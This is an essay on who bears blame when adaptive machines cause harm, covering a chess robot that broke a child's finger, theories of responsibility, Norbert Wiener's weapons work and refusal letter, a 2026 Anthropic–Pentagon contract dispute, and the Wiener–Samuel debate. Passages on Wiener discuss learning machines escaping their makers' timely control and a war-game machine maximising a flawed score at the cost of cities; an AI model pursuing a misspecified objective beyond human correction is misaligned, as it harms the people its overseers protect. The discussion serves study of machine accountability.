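# Who is to blame when an adaptive machine does harm: from Wiener's cybernetics to autonomous weapons

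## What blame requires, and what makes a machine adaptive

When a machine injures or kills someone, it is usually not especially hard to decide who, if anyone, deserves blame. If a boiler bursts, an inquiry looks for the person who built it badly or neglected it. The question is harder for adaptive machines, which change their behaviour in response to what happens to them, because the people who build and run them may not know what they will do. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was already worrying about such machines in the 1940s, when he founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers have argued about them since, and much of the recent argument concerns weapons.

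On 19 July 2022 a seven-year-old boy was playing against a robot arm at the Moscow Chess Open. The arm took one of his pieces, and he replied before it had finished its move. The gripper closed on his finger and held it for several seconds, until four adults freed him. The finger was broken, and he finished the tournament in a cast. The Irish Times' *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (2022) collected the explanations that followed. Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, said that the boy had apparently violated the safety rules by not waiting. The grandmaster Sergey Karjakin attributed the accident to some kind of software error. The parents reportedly contacted the public prosecutor. *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament* (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022) reproduces a statement by Sergey Lazarev, president of the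 Moscow Chess Federation, who said that his federation had rented the robot and had "nothing to do with" it, and that the operators had apparently "overlooked some flaws".

Did the blame lie with the child, the people who built the arm, the people who ran it, the federation that rented it, or the arm itself?

### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsibility" has several senses, and people confuse them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four, and *Hart on Responsibility* recounts the story of a drunken sea captain that he used to illustrate them. For machines, it helps to separate five.

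Causal responsibility is the weakest kind. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives the example of a careful scientist who stumbles when a fly gets in her eye, drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but nobody would condemn her for them. In Moscow, the arm was a cause of the fracture, as were the boy's quick reply and the federation's decision to rent the machine. Identifying these causes is not enough to determine who is to blame.

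The duties of a role exist before anything goes wrong. Whoever supplies a robot arm for use beside children has a duty to make it safe around hands, the operator has a duty to watch it, and the host of a children's event ought to check the machines the children will be near. Anyone who neglects such a duty may be to blame if harm follows.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what one did. Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of a driver who hits your parked car. You don't blame her straight away, but you expect an explanation. She might justify herself (a small boy ran into the road, and hitting your car was the lesser harm) or offer an excuse (she maintains her car properly and the steering suddenly failed). Either reply averts blame while accepting that she had something to answer for. Duff thinks this duty is strict in ordinary morality, so we must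 answer even for harm we cause by faultless accident. Lazarev promised to find out what had happened and to help the family. He could also have offered a decent excuse, since the robot had played at many events without trouble. Instead, by saying that the federation had "nothing to do with the robot", he denied that it had anything to answer for, which is hard to accept from the body that rented the machine.

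Liability here means a legal duty to pay or to be punished, though Duff also uses the word for moral blame. A person can be liable without being at fault. Duff describes an English offence under which a man is guilty of being found drunk in a highway even if police officers carried him there. He calls that unjust, unless the man got drunk voluntarily, because a conviction condemns the person convicted. A duty to pay compensation without fault is easier to defend. If suppliers had to pay for every injury their robots caused, the boy would get his money without anyone having to show that the supplier was careless.

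A person is blameworthy if they deserve resentment or censure. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson explained blame through "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, gratitude and indignation, which respond to the good or ill will we see in another person's conduct. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a book on Strawson, contrasts these with frustration and disappointment, which we can feel even where there is no good or ill will, as when a door jams. Monash Lens' *A robot breaks a seven-year-old's finger* reports that people joked after the accident that the robot was a "sore loser". The joke works because everyone knows the robot had no temper to lose. Strawson also thought some people were partly exempt from reactive attitudes because of who or how they are, and The Open University's teaching material on the essay gives a child as an example.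 So even if the boy did break a rule, Smagin was blaming the person in the room who was least fit to be blamed.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an act only if she had control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without Consciousness*, traces these two conditions through Hart back to Aristotle. Duff illustrates them with a broken Ming vase. If you broke it because a child rushing down the hall knocked you into it, you lacked control. If you broke it by opening a door that someone had just put it behind, you did not know it was there and could not have been expected to.

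On one common view, control means that the agent could have done otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a less demanding notion, guidance control, which does not depend on that ability and so survives even if determinism is true. Fischer and Ravizza, in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, state it to a first approximation as follows: the act issues from the agent's own mechanism, and that mechanism is responsive to reasons. "Mechanism" here means whatever process leads to the act, for instance ordinary deliberation. It has to be her own, which rules out an act that someone else has implanted in her by manipulation. And it has to be such that, given a good enough reason to act differently, it would at least sometimes lead her to do so. An operator who switches on the chess robot in the morning passes this test if news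 of a faulty gripper would have led her to leave it off. A sleepwalker who presses the same switch fails it. (Writers on weapons later adapted the idea into two conditions of human control, tracking and tracing.)

Nobody in the hall had guidance control over the gripper in the second when it closed, but *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that this does not clear everyone of blame. It gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not steer at the time, but he knew of the risk, weighed it and chose to drive, and most people would hold him responsible. Duff describes a driver who is left unconscious by a fit that nobody could have foreseen, and concludes that the collision is not something she did at all. The two drivers had equally little control at the moment of impact, and the verdicts differ because of what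 each could have known when setting out.

This matters for machines because a machine usually does harm after people have stopped directly controlling it. If control over the earlier decision is enough, blame depends mostly on the knowledge condition. Some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. That view is natural for machines, because someone who starts a machine and walks away controls it only as far as she can predict what it will do.

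Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a harm to be blamed for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes the case of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, breaking her arm. Some philosophers would blame him for the broken arm only if he believed that an event of exactly that kind could result. Others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. On the strict view, the designer of the chess robot is to blame for the fracture only if he had thought of a broken finger. The looser view requires only that he thought the arm might injure a person who reached across the board. Much of the disagreement about learning machines depends on this choice, because their designers can often foresee the kind of harm but hardly ever the particular instance.

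The designer may also have given no thought to hands. That would be negligence, for which we blame people when they did not foresee a harm that they could and should have foreseen. Suppose John took the button for a light switch because he had thrown away the operating booklet without reading it. His ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers think that culpable ignorance is at most a partial excuse. Duff adds that negligence is enough for moral blame, though often not for a criminal conviction.

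A serious objection is that if John is to blame for his ignorance only because he discarded the booklet, he must have met the knowledge condition for *that* act too. He must have realised that he was wrongly leaving himself uninformed, and people seldom do. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy have each argued for a version of this regress, which threatens to excuse nearly all careless people. The reply that fits machines best is to drop the requirement of awareness. On this view a person is blameworthy if she had the capacity and the opportunity to notice the danger, nothing serious stood in her way, and she still failed to notice it. George Sher gives the example of a mother who forgets her dog in a hot car while she sorts out a mix-up at her children's school. She bears the dog no ill will and never decides to neglect it, yet most readers blame her. Zimmerman's side can answer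 that such intuitions mislead, because a bad outcome makes people see a lack of concern that was never there. But excusing every engineer who had not thought about safety would reward not thinking about it, which seems a strong reason to keep blaming people for negligence.

By that standard the chess robot is a fairly clear case. On the reported facts, most of the blame belongs to the supplier and some to the organisers. An industrial arm killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in 1979, and the Irish Times article cites a study that put such deaths in the United States at about one a year, so anyone who builds with these arms should know that they can crush a person who gets in the way. BusinessGhana's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old's finger during tournament in Russia* mentions two ordinary remedies, a camera that stops the arm when a foreign object appears over the board and a limit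 on the arm's force. Lazarev maintained that the children had been told to wait, according to Information Age's *Chess robot broke finger of child opponent*, but a spoken warning to a seven-year-old is a poor substitute for either.

### Four kinds of machine

The case is easy largely because the arm was so simple. Four versions of it show what changes as a machine becomes adaptive.

The first version follows fixed rules. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes typical industrial robots as carrying out completely defined scripts, with minimal sensor input and no learning. The Moscow arm seems to have been close to this in how it handled hands. Fixed rules can still surprise the designer who wrote them, because programs contain mistakes and nobody can work through every combination of circumstances in advance. But the designer can read the rules, and anyone who asks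 what the gripper will do when a finger is where a chess piece should be can find out before a child is hurt.

A machine with feedback measures the result of what it does and corrects itself. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. Its designer can say what it will do at any given temperature, but not when the heating will run next Tuesday, since that depends on the weather and on who leaves a window open. She also has to foresee what will reach the sensor, because a lamp beside the thermostat will warm it and leave the room cold. Yet feedback can make a machine easier to answer for as well as more adaptive, and it would have improved the chess robot. Robin Kirschner, who tests robot arms at the Technical University of Munich, told MIRMI, the university's robotics institute, that the Moscow arm was not tactile, whereas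 the arms in her laboratory sense contact and can respond by stopping.

In the third version, the machine has learned before its release. Suppose the supplier adds a camera and trains a neural network on thousands of photographs so that the arm halts whenever a hand appears, then freezes the network and ships the machine. The designer chose the photographs, the training procedure and the measure of success, but she did not write the resulting rule. As Müller points out, she does not really know which patterns in the data the system is using. She can no longer work out from the rule what the machine will do in a situation she has not tried, such as when a child's hand appears, if nearly all the hands in the photographs belonged to adults. She has to test the machine instead. Testing is a fair substitute as long as the network stays frozen, because the machine in the tournament hall is then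 the same one she tested.

The fourth version keeps learning while in use. Sony's robot dog AIBO, which first appeared in 1999, learned to respond to its owner's phrases and adapted its walk to the owner's house. Suppose that after each game the operator marks every halt as needed or needless, and the hand detector's network adjusts. Over a month of games with patient adults, she marks most halts as needless, and the arm becomes slower to stop. When a child then sits down to play, the machine no longer follows the rule described by the factory tests. The designer did not choose the new rule, and neither did the operator, who only marked the halts. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, in which someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

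Even here the designer can build in a limit on force that learning cannot change. She also knows roughly what can go wrong, because an arm over a chessboard can do only a few kinds of harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes the same point about self-driving cars, which everyone knows might hit a cyclist even though nobody can predict where or when. The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable. Real machines mostly combine the four kinds, with a learned part inside a frame of fixed rules, so it is worth finding out which part caused the harm.

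### Candidates for blame, and the case of weapons

The designer is whoever specifies, programs, trains or manufactures the machine, and the operator is whoever sets it to work or supervises it. In war there is also a commander, who orders its use and may never touch it. Organisations are involved too, such as the firm that supplied the chess robot and the federation that rented it. When several people contribute to a harm, it can be very difficult to say how responsible each one is. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, one man had slept while the doors stood open, another had not checked them, and the ship's designers had also made mistakes. The difficulty there was to divide blame among several people who were at fault, whereas in a responsibility gap there is no one to blame.

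The last candidate for blame is the machine. The chess robot does not qualify, because its gripper could respond to the position of a piece but not to a reason for letting go, such as the boy's pain. There is also no point in censuring something that censure cannot affect. Whether this holds for every possible machine is a further question.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes such weapons as based mainly on machine learning, but the definition does not require learning. A gun turret with a heat sensor and one fixed instruction, to fire at any warm object that crosses a line, meets the definition without learning anything. Its designer can state exactly what it will do, but the commander who switches it on still does not know whether an enemy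 soldier or a farmer will cross the line. Conversely, a system that learns a great deal but only proposes targets for a person to approve or reject is not an autonomous weapon system. A commander can therefore be ignorant of the rule the weapon follows or of the people it will meet, and learning contributes only to the first kind of ignorance.

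## Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor and his refusal to help build missiles

Unlike the chess robot, which broke a finger by accident, a weapon does harm when it works as intended, so its builders can hardly say they never expected it to hurt anyone. Wiener had to think about this early, because cybernetics grew out of his work on a weapon. On 20 September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and asked for "some corner of activity" in which he might be useful (Galison, 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). He spent the next few years working on the anti-aircraft predictor with the engineer Julian Bigelow.

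### How the predictor worked

An aircraft flying at 100 metres a second covers a kilometre in the ten seconds that a shell might need to reach it, so the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be. This is easy if the pilot flies straight and level, because the gunner only has to extend the line, but pilots under fire swerve.

Wiener and Bigelow reasoned that a pilot does not swerve entirely at random, because his aircraft can turn only so fast and he needs time to react. Wiener biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, quoted in Quiet Babylon's *AA Guns and the Birth of Cybernetics*, describe the resulting path as irregular "but not purely capricious". The predictor therefore treated the path as a statistical series, a sequence of numbers in which earlier values help predict later ones.

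A simplified version shows the mathematics. Let x(t) be the aircraft's sideways distance from a straight course at time t, and let L be the time the shell takes to arrive. The predictor adds up recent positions, each multiplied by a weight:

predicted x(t + L) = w₀·x(t) + w₁·x(t − 1) + w₂·x(t − 2) + …

The best weights are those that make the average squared error as small as possible. To find them, one needs to know only how strongly positions k seconds apart tend to go together, which is the average of x(t)·x(t − k) over many past observations. If r(k) stands for that average, the weights solve the equations

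r(L + j) = w₀·r(j) + w₁·r(j − 1) + w₂·r(j − 2) + …  for j = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose the predictor uses only the current position, aircraft typically stray 50 metres from the straight course, and the correlation between an aircraft's position now and its position when the shell arrives is 0.6. The weight is 0.6, so the best guess is that an aircraft 40 metres to the left now will be 24 metres to the left when the shell arrives. The typical error falls from 50 metres to 40. This modest gain depends on the pilot behaving like the pilots whose flights supplied the averages.

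An operator keeps the aircraft in his sights, the predictor works out its future position and turns the gun towards it, and the gun fires. The aircraft moves on, the operator corrects his aim, and the cycle repeats, forming a feedback loop that includes the operator. The pilot also corrects his course in response to what he sees, so Najafi and Galison (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, stress how much the project depended on the kind of enemy Wiener imagined in the cockpit. Wiener developed a general science from the likeness between gunner, pilot and machine, and named it cybernetics after the Greek word for a steersman.

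The guns that later defended London used a simpler device, the M-9 gun director from Bell Laboratories, which went into production in 1942 without the latest results on predicting curved flight. It assumed that the target kept a constant height, according to Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, and it worked best against aircraft that flew straight and level, which bomber crews soon learned to avoid doing. In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London, which had no pilots and so did not dodge. Between 18 June and 17 July the automated guns shot down 343 of them, about a tenth of the attack. From then until the end of August they shot down 1,286, or 34 per cent. Mindell also credits radar, which tracked the targets, and new fuses, which set off shells close to them. The improvement followed a move to the coast and probably owed something to visiting engineers.

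The guns were moved because crews south of London could fire only after identifying the target, and only if no British fighter was chasing it, while over the Channel they could fire without limit. A predictor computes where to shoot, but in 1944 commanders still decided what to shoot at and when. If a battery had brought down a British fighter, an inquiry into who was responsible would have looked at the identification rule and at whoever broke it.

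### The letter of 1947

After the war, a scientist at a large aircraft company that was developing guided missiles asked Wiener for a paper. Wiener had written it for the National Defense Research Committee, which had overseen American work on aiming guns. He published his refusal as an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly, titled *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

Wiener accepted that the scholars' custom of giving information to anyone who seriously wanted it was one of the great traditions of science. But Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown him that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would do nothing to protect Americans. He would therefore take responsibility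 for choosing whom he told, and he did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

The letter does not state its premises, but its argument seems to need three: the supplier can foresee that the person asking will probably use the knowledge to do serious wrong, the knowledge would contribute to that wrong, and the supplier can withhold it. If all three hold and he supplies it anyway, he shares the blame, although the commander who orders the bombing may deserve much more of it. Foresight and the power to withhold correspond to the usual conditions for blame, knowledge and control. The premises also explain why nobody blames the author of a calculus textbook for missiles. Her book helps missile engineers along with everyone else who uses calculus, and unlike Wiener, who knew who was asking and for what purpose, she has no particular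 reason to expect harm from any one reader.

Wiener's account of the foreseeable use of guided missiles was too strong. They can also shoot down bombers, and Mindell describes the shells that defended London, which sensed when they were near a target, as very simple guided missiles. Wiener needed only the weaker claim that these missiles would probably kill many civilians, which was reasonable less than two years after Hiroshima. That claim also makes his conduct consistent, since he gave his mathematics to a gun meant to stop bombers and withheld it from a weapon he expected to be used for bombing.

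### Two objections

Wiener largely conceded that the company would get the work elsewhere if he refused. The paper belonged to a government body, and the engineer could obtain it there with enough effort, so Wiener could "only protest *pro forma*". He was still glad that the paper was out of print, because the request gave him an occasion to raise the moral question in public, and he drew other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could decide for themselves. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the American socialist paper Labor Action, called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and thought that critics with lower moral standards than Wiener's had made the better argument.

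Those critics were partly right, because a refusal that changes nothing saves nobody. But someone who supplies the work can still share the blame, just as a getaway driver is not excused because the gang had another driver ready. The objection is a better argument against the usefulness of refusing than against the supplier's share of the blame. Even then, it holds only if the substitute is as good, quick and cheap, and the refusal persuades nobody else.

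The other objection is that in a democracy the elected government decides which weapons the country needs, and nobody elected Wiener. He wrote that wartime secrecy had gone so far that in peacetime it would make scientists wholly irresponsible, and that he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate". This partly answers the objection by explaining why he wanted a say, but it doesn't show that his judgment should prevail over the government's.

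A better reply is that Wiener left the government free to hand over the paper and declined only to help in person. An elected government's right to build missiles does not by itself give every mathematician a duty to work on them. The objection is stronger when the person refusing is the only possible supplier, since a refusal is then close to a veto, or when a supplier sells a product but keeps control over how the buyer uses it.

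### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, fell out with the US defence department, now also called the Department of War, over limits of that kind. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and on 26 February it refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

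Anthropic argues that AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates rights, according to a Reuters report in The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The Pentagon answers that private companies should not be able to limit military action. Government lawyers added that the restrictions left the armed forces unsure what they could use Claude for and might disable military systems during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, complained on television in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ban he described is much wider than the two prohibitions in the court's account.

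The courts have split, partly because the department relied on two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently blocked one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear deaths if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The majority held that this second statute does not require a hostile motive,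 but the dissenting judge disagreed.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing likely. For now, the California injunction and the second designation both stand.

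Wiener's premises apply to Anthropic, but he feared missiles that would work as intended, whereas Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons is that its models might fail. Unlike Wiener's objection, Anthropic's would lapse if the models became reliable enough. If a company says publicly that its model is unfit for a weapon and then sells it for that weapon anyway, it cannot later call a wrongful killing unforeseeable, and neither can a department that heard the warning and went ahead.

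Other suppliers were available from the start. The department had awarded contracts of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, according to AFN's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам*. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks. So the refusal may not keep AI models out of autonomous weapons. But the availability of other suppliers also weakens the complaint about democracy, because a company has no veto over a government that can replace it.

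The department's best argument is that a commander who has built a plan around a model needs to know before the operation that it will work as planned, because a supplier who objects halfway through could get people killed. This is a good reason to settle the limits in advance or buy from someone else, but not to punish a supplier for stating its limits before the contract is signed. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a related warning from seventeen former officials, who wrote in a brief supporting a rehearing that no company can keep its promises about safety if any safeguard the department dislikes may bring a designation. In Wiener's terms, the penalty makes the power to withhold harder for a supplier to use.

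The military kept using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Wiener withheld his work from the missile engineers altogether, while Anthropic refused only two uses and sold the model for others. Anthropic is answerable for its contribution to the permitted uses even if the bombing was justified, but it would be blameworthy only if the bombing was wrong and the company could have known that its model would help.

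## The checkers program that beat its author: Wiener against Samuel

Wiener could refuse the missile engineers because he had a fair idea of what they would do with his paper. Someone who builds a machine that learns may be much less able to predict what it will do. In the last years of his life, Wiener's favourite example was a checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. After some hours of practice, it could beat Samuel. In 1960 the two men disagreed in the journal *Science* about what this meant for the people who make such machines.

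### How the program changed its own rule

In principle a checkers player could follow every line of play to the end of the game, but there are far too many of them. Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score. The University of Texas at Austin's *Samuel's Checkers Program* describes the score as a weighted average of features of the position, such as piece advantage (how many more pieces the program has than its opponent), mobility (how freely those pieces can move) and control of the centre. With only two features, and adding instead of averaging, it looks like this:

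score = w₁ × piece advantage + w₂ × mobility

Suppose w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 1. The program can move to position A, where it is one piece ahead and has a mobility of 2, or to position B, where the sides are level and it has a mobility of 5. A scores 10 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 12 and B scores 10 × 0 + 1 × 5 = 5, so the program moves to A. Now suppose it loses a run of games in which it captured pieces greedily and left its own with nowhere to go, and it adjusts the weights to 4 and 2. A now scores 8 and B scores 10, so the program moves to B, even though nobody wrote a rule for giving up a one-piece lead in exchange for mobility.

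B comes out ahead whenever w₂ is more than a third of w₁. To predict the choice, Samuel would have to know the ratio of the weights at that moment, and the ratio depends on games that the program had not yet played when he finished writing it. (In the real program he kept the weight on piece advantage fixed and let the others change around it. This makes no difference to the example, since weights of 10 and 5 lead to the same choice as 4 and 2.)

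Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), describes the adjustment in general terms. The machine stops playing and reviews its past games, scoring the weightings instead of the moves. Weights of 10, 3 and 2 for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces might, for example, go with more wins than weights of 9, 4 and 4. But one cannot tell from a win at the end of a long game which moves earned it, a difficulty that computer scientists call the credit assignment problem. Samuel avoided part of this problem by having the program compare its score for the current position with the score it reached by looking several moves ahead. If the later score was higher, the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour.

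In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of playing time. He had given it the rules, a "sense of direction" and an incomplete, partly overlapping list of features he thought were relevant to the game. He did not specify the features' signs or weights, so the program had to learn from play whether each feature was good or bad and how much it mattered.

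The program was never as good as its reputation. The University of Texas at Austin puts it at championship level, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which recounts a famous game against Robert Nealey, says that the work left people with the false impression that checkers was a "solved" game. But Samuel admitted in 1967, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the program still could not outplay checker masters. Samuel was no expert, and according to Wiener he was beating it again after a little more instruction and practice. Wiener's argument depends only on the period when the program was beating Samuel.

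### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common opinion that nothing can come out of a machine that has not gone into it. People inferred from this that a machine's maker always controls it and can correct it at any time. Wiener replied that programs like Samuel's "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them", because their maker may not have foreseen their tactics or even the weighting behind their strategy.

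Samuel could stop his checkers program, print out the weights and put back the old ones. He had also decided what it could not learn. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, distinguished a machine's preferences, which experience can change, from its constraints, which are fixed. If the rules of chess are constraints, a chess machine can learn new tactics but will go on playing chess. If they are only preferences, it may turn without warning into a machine that does something else. A designer who leaves as a preference something that should be a constraint can answer for that choice, even though she cannot say what the machine will learn.

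Wiener's main worry was about time. He granted that people may be able to understand anything their machines do, sooner or later. But the machine may have finished its task long before they understand it, and criticism that comes after the damage is useless. Wiener gave the example of a driver who runs into a wall before he can react. At 20 metres a second, a driver who needs a second and a half to see the wall and brake has gone 30 metres before the car begins to slow, which is no help if the wall is 25 metres away. In general, people can prevent a harm only if

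time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is past repair

A faster machine reduces the right-hand side. The left-hand side can grow when the machine learns, because an engineer can no longer find out what it is doing by reading the original program.

An off switch is therefore not enough. Wiener compared the person in charge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he does not feel where his limbs are. A factory owner who programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible can stop it whenever he likes, but he may still go bankrupt if only a warehouse full of unsalable bottles shows him that he should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen even if the factory is not especially fast and does not learn. The owner lacked sales figures that he could have arranged to get, so a person who says he did not know in time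 may still be at fault for how he set things up.

Wiener was most frightened by the use of learning machines in nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that governments would let them decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine would have to practise on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Suppose that a game awards 3 points for each enemy base destroyed and deducts 1 for each base lost, and that an all-out strike would destroy 90 enemy bases and lose 100 of one's own. The strike scores 270 − 100 = 170 and holding fire scores 0, so the machine strikes. The score does not count cities. Wiener called this a "nominal victory on points" that sacrifices everything the country cares about. More practice would not help, because it improves the machine's play under the scoring rule without testing whether the rule is any good.

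Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He had little faith in fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. He thought them useful against a danger somebody has already understood, but nearly useless against one nobody has recognised.

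### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote. It has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who denied this must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

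As an account of the checkers program, this is largely right. Samuel chose the aim behind the move to B in the example above, which was to win at checkers, and he also designed the procedure that changed the weights. The program also counts against one of Wiener's comparisons. He had written that slaveholders want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, that nobody can be completely both, and that we would face the same problem as machines improved. But a clever slave is hard to command because he has purposes of his own, and Samuel's program got better at checkers without acquiring any.

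Samuel's reply is much weaker as a refutation of Wiener. He was right that a program and its inputs determine what comes out, but to refute Wiener he would have had to show that the programmer also knows what will come out, or can find out in time to stop it. Someone who writes a multiplication program has, in a sense, put in the product of every pair of numbers, but he does not know most of those products and may be astonished by one of them. A machine can also surprise its maker without magic or a will, just as landslides regularly surprise people.

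People other than the programmer also shape a learning machine. It takes part of its style of play from its opponents, and Wiener warned that badly chosen opponents might more or less ruin a good machine, as the wrong riders spoil a horse. If an operator lets beginners train a chess machine for a month and it then plays badly, the designer can fairly blame the operator.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had taken up the underlying puzzle in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?" He answered that it can, and his model was natural selection, which produced eyes and wings although nobody knew how to design them. A designer can let chance vary the machine's play and keep the variations that win. For instance, she might have a checkers program alter its weights at random and keep a change only if the new version beats the old one in most of their next hundred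 games. She needs to know hardly anything about good checkers, as long as she can tell who has won. Wiener remarked that people may be in great doubt about how to win a game, but not about whether somebody has won it. Ashby's argument shows that a machine's skill need not first have been in its designer's head, although the designer still picks the test that determines which variations survive.

Wiener's argument for the same conclusion was worse than Ashby's. In *God and Golem* he conceded that in one sense the designer had built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but denied that Samuel had foreseen its new habits, because if he had, he should have had no difficulty beating it. This doesn't follow, because a program that learns nothing, and whose weights its author knows by heart, can still beat him by looking further ahead than he can. Samuel's 1959 paper provides better evidence,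 since it shows that he left the weights and signs open because he did not know what they should be, and had the program set them through play.

### Wiener on people who blame machines

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later the mathematician P. R. Masani, who edited Wiener's collected works, sent Samuel an early paper of Wiener's for comment. Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and in one draft he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". But he considered Wiener's 1952 conclusion, that the dangers of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", still valid.

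The complaint about flaying the computer is unfair, at least to Wiener, who had never stopped holding people responsible. He had written that the danger comes from what people make of the machine. Anyone who throws a decision on a machine, whether or not it can learn, will "cast his responsibility to the winds", he said, and find it coming back on the whirlwind. He took the same view of people who leave their decisions to armies, corporations and government bureaus, in which human beings serve as cogs and levers. A few weeks before he died, a reporter asked him about predictions that machines would become smarter than man. He replied in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that if people let this happen, it would be "suicide", not assassination by the machine.

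In *God and Golem* Wiener called this sort of person the gadget worshipper. Such a man admires machines for their speed and accuracy, but Wiener suspected that he also wants to avoid personal responsibility for dangerous decisions. He may place it on chance, on superiors whose policies he cannot question, or on a device that he does not fully understand but takes to be objective. Wiener admitted that this motive was hard to establish in any particular case. He saw the same motive when shipwrecked sailors draw lots to settle whom they will eat first, and when armies issue some blank cartridges to a firing squad so that each man can tell himself he may not have killed anyone. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, also shifted responsibility in his defence, and Wiener expected the official who started the next atomic war to soothe his conscience in the same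 way.

Ignorance is a poor excuse in all these cases. A soldier in the firing squad does not know whether his rifle held a live round, but he knew before he fired that it probably did. Likewise, an official who does not know why the machine recommended a strike is responsible for his own ignorance, because he agreed to follow its recommendations knowing that some of them might be terrible.

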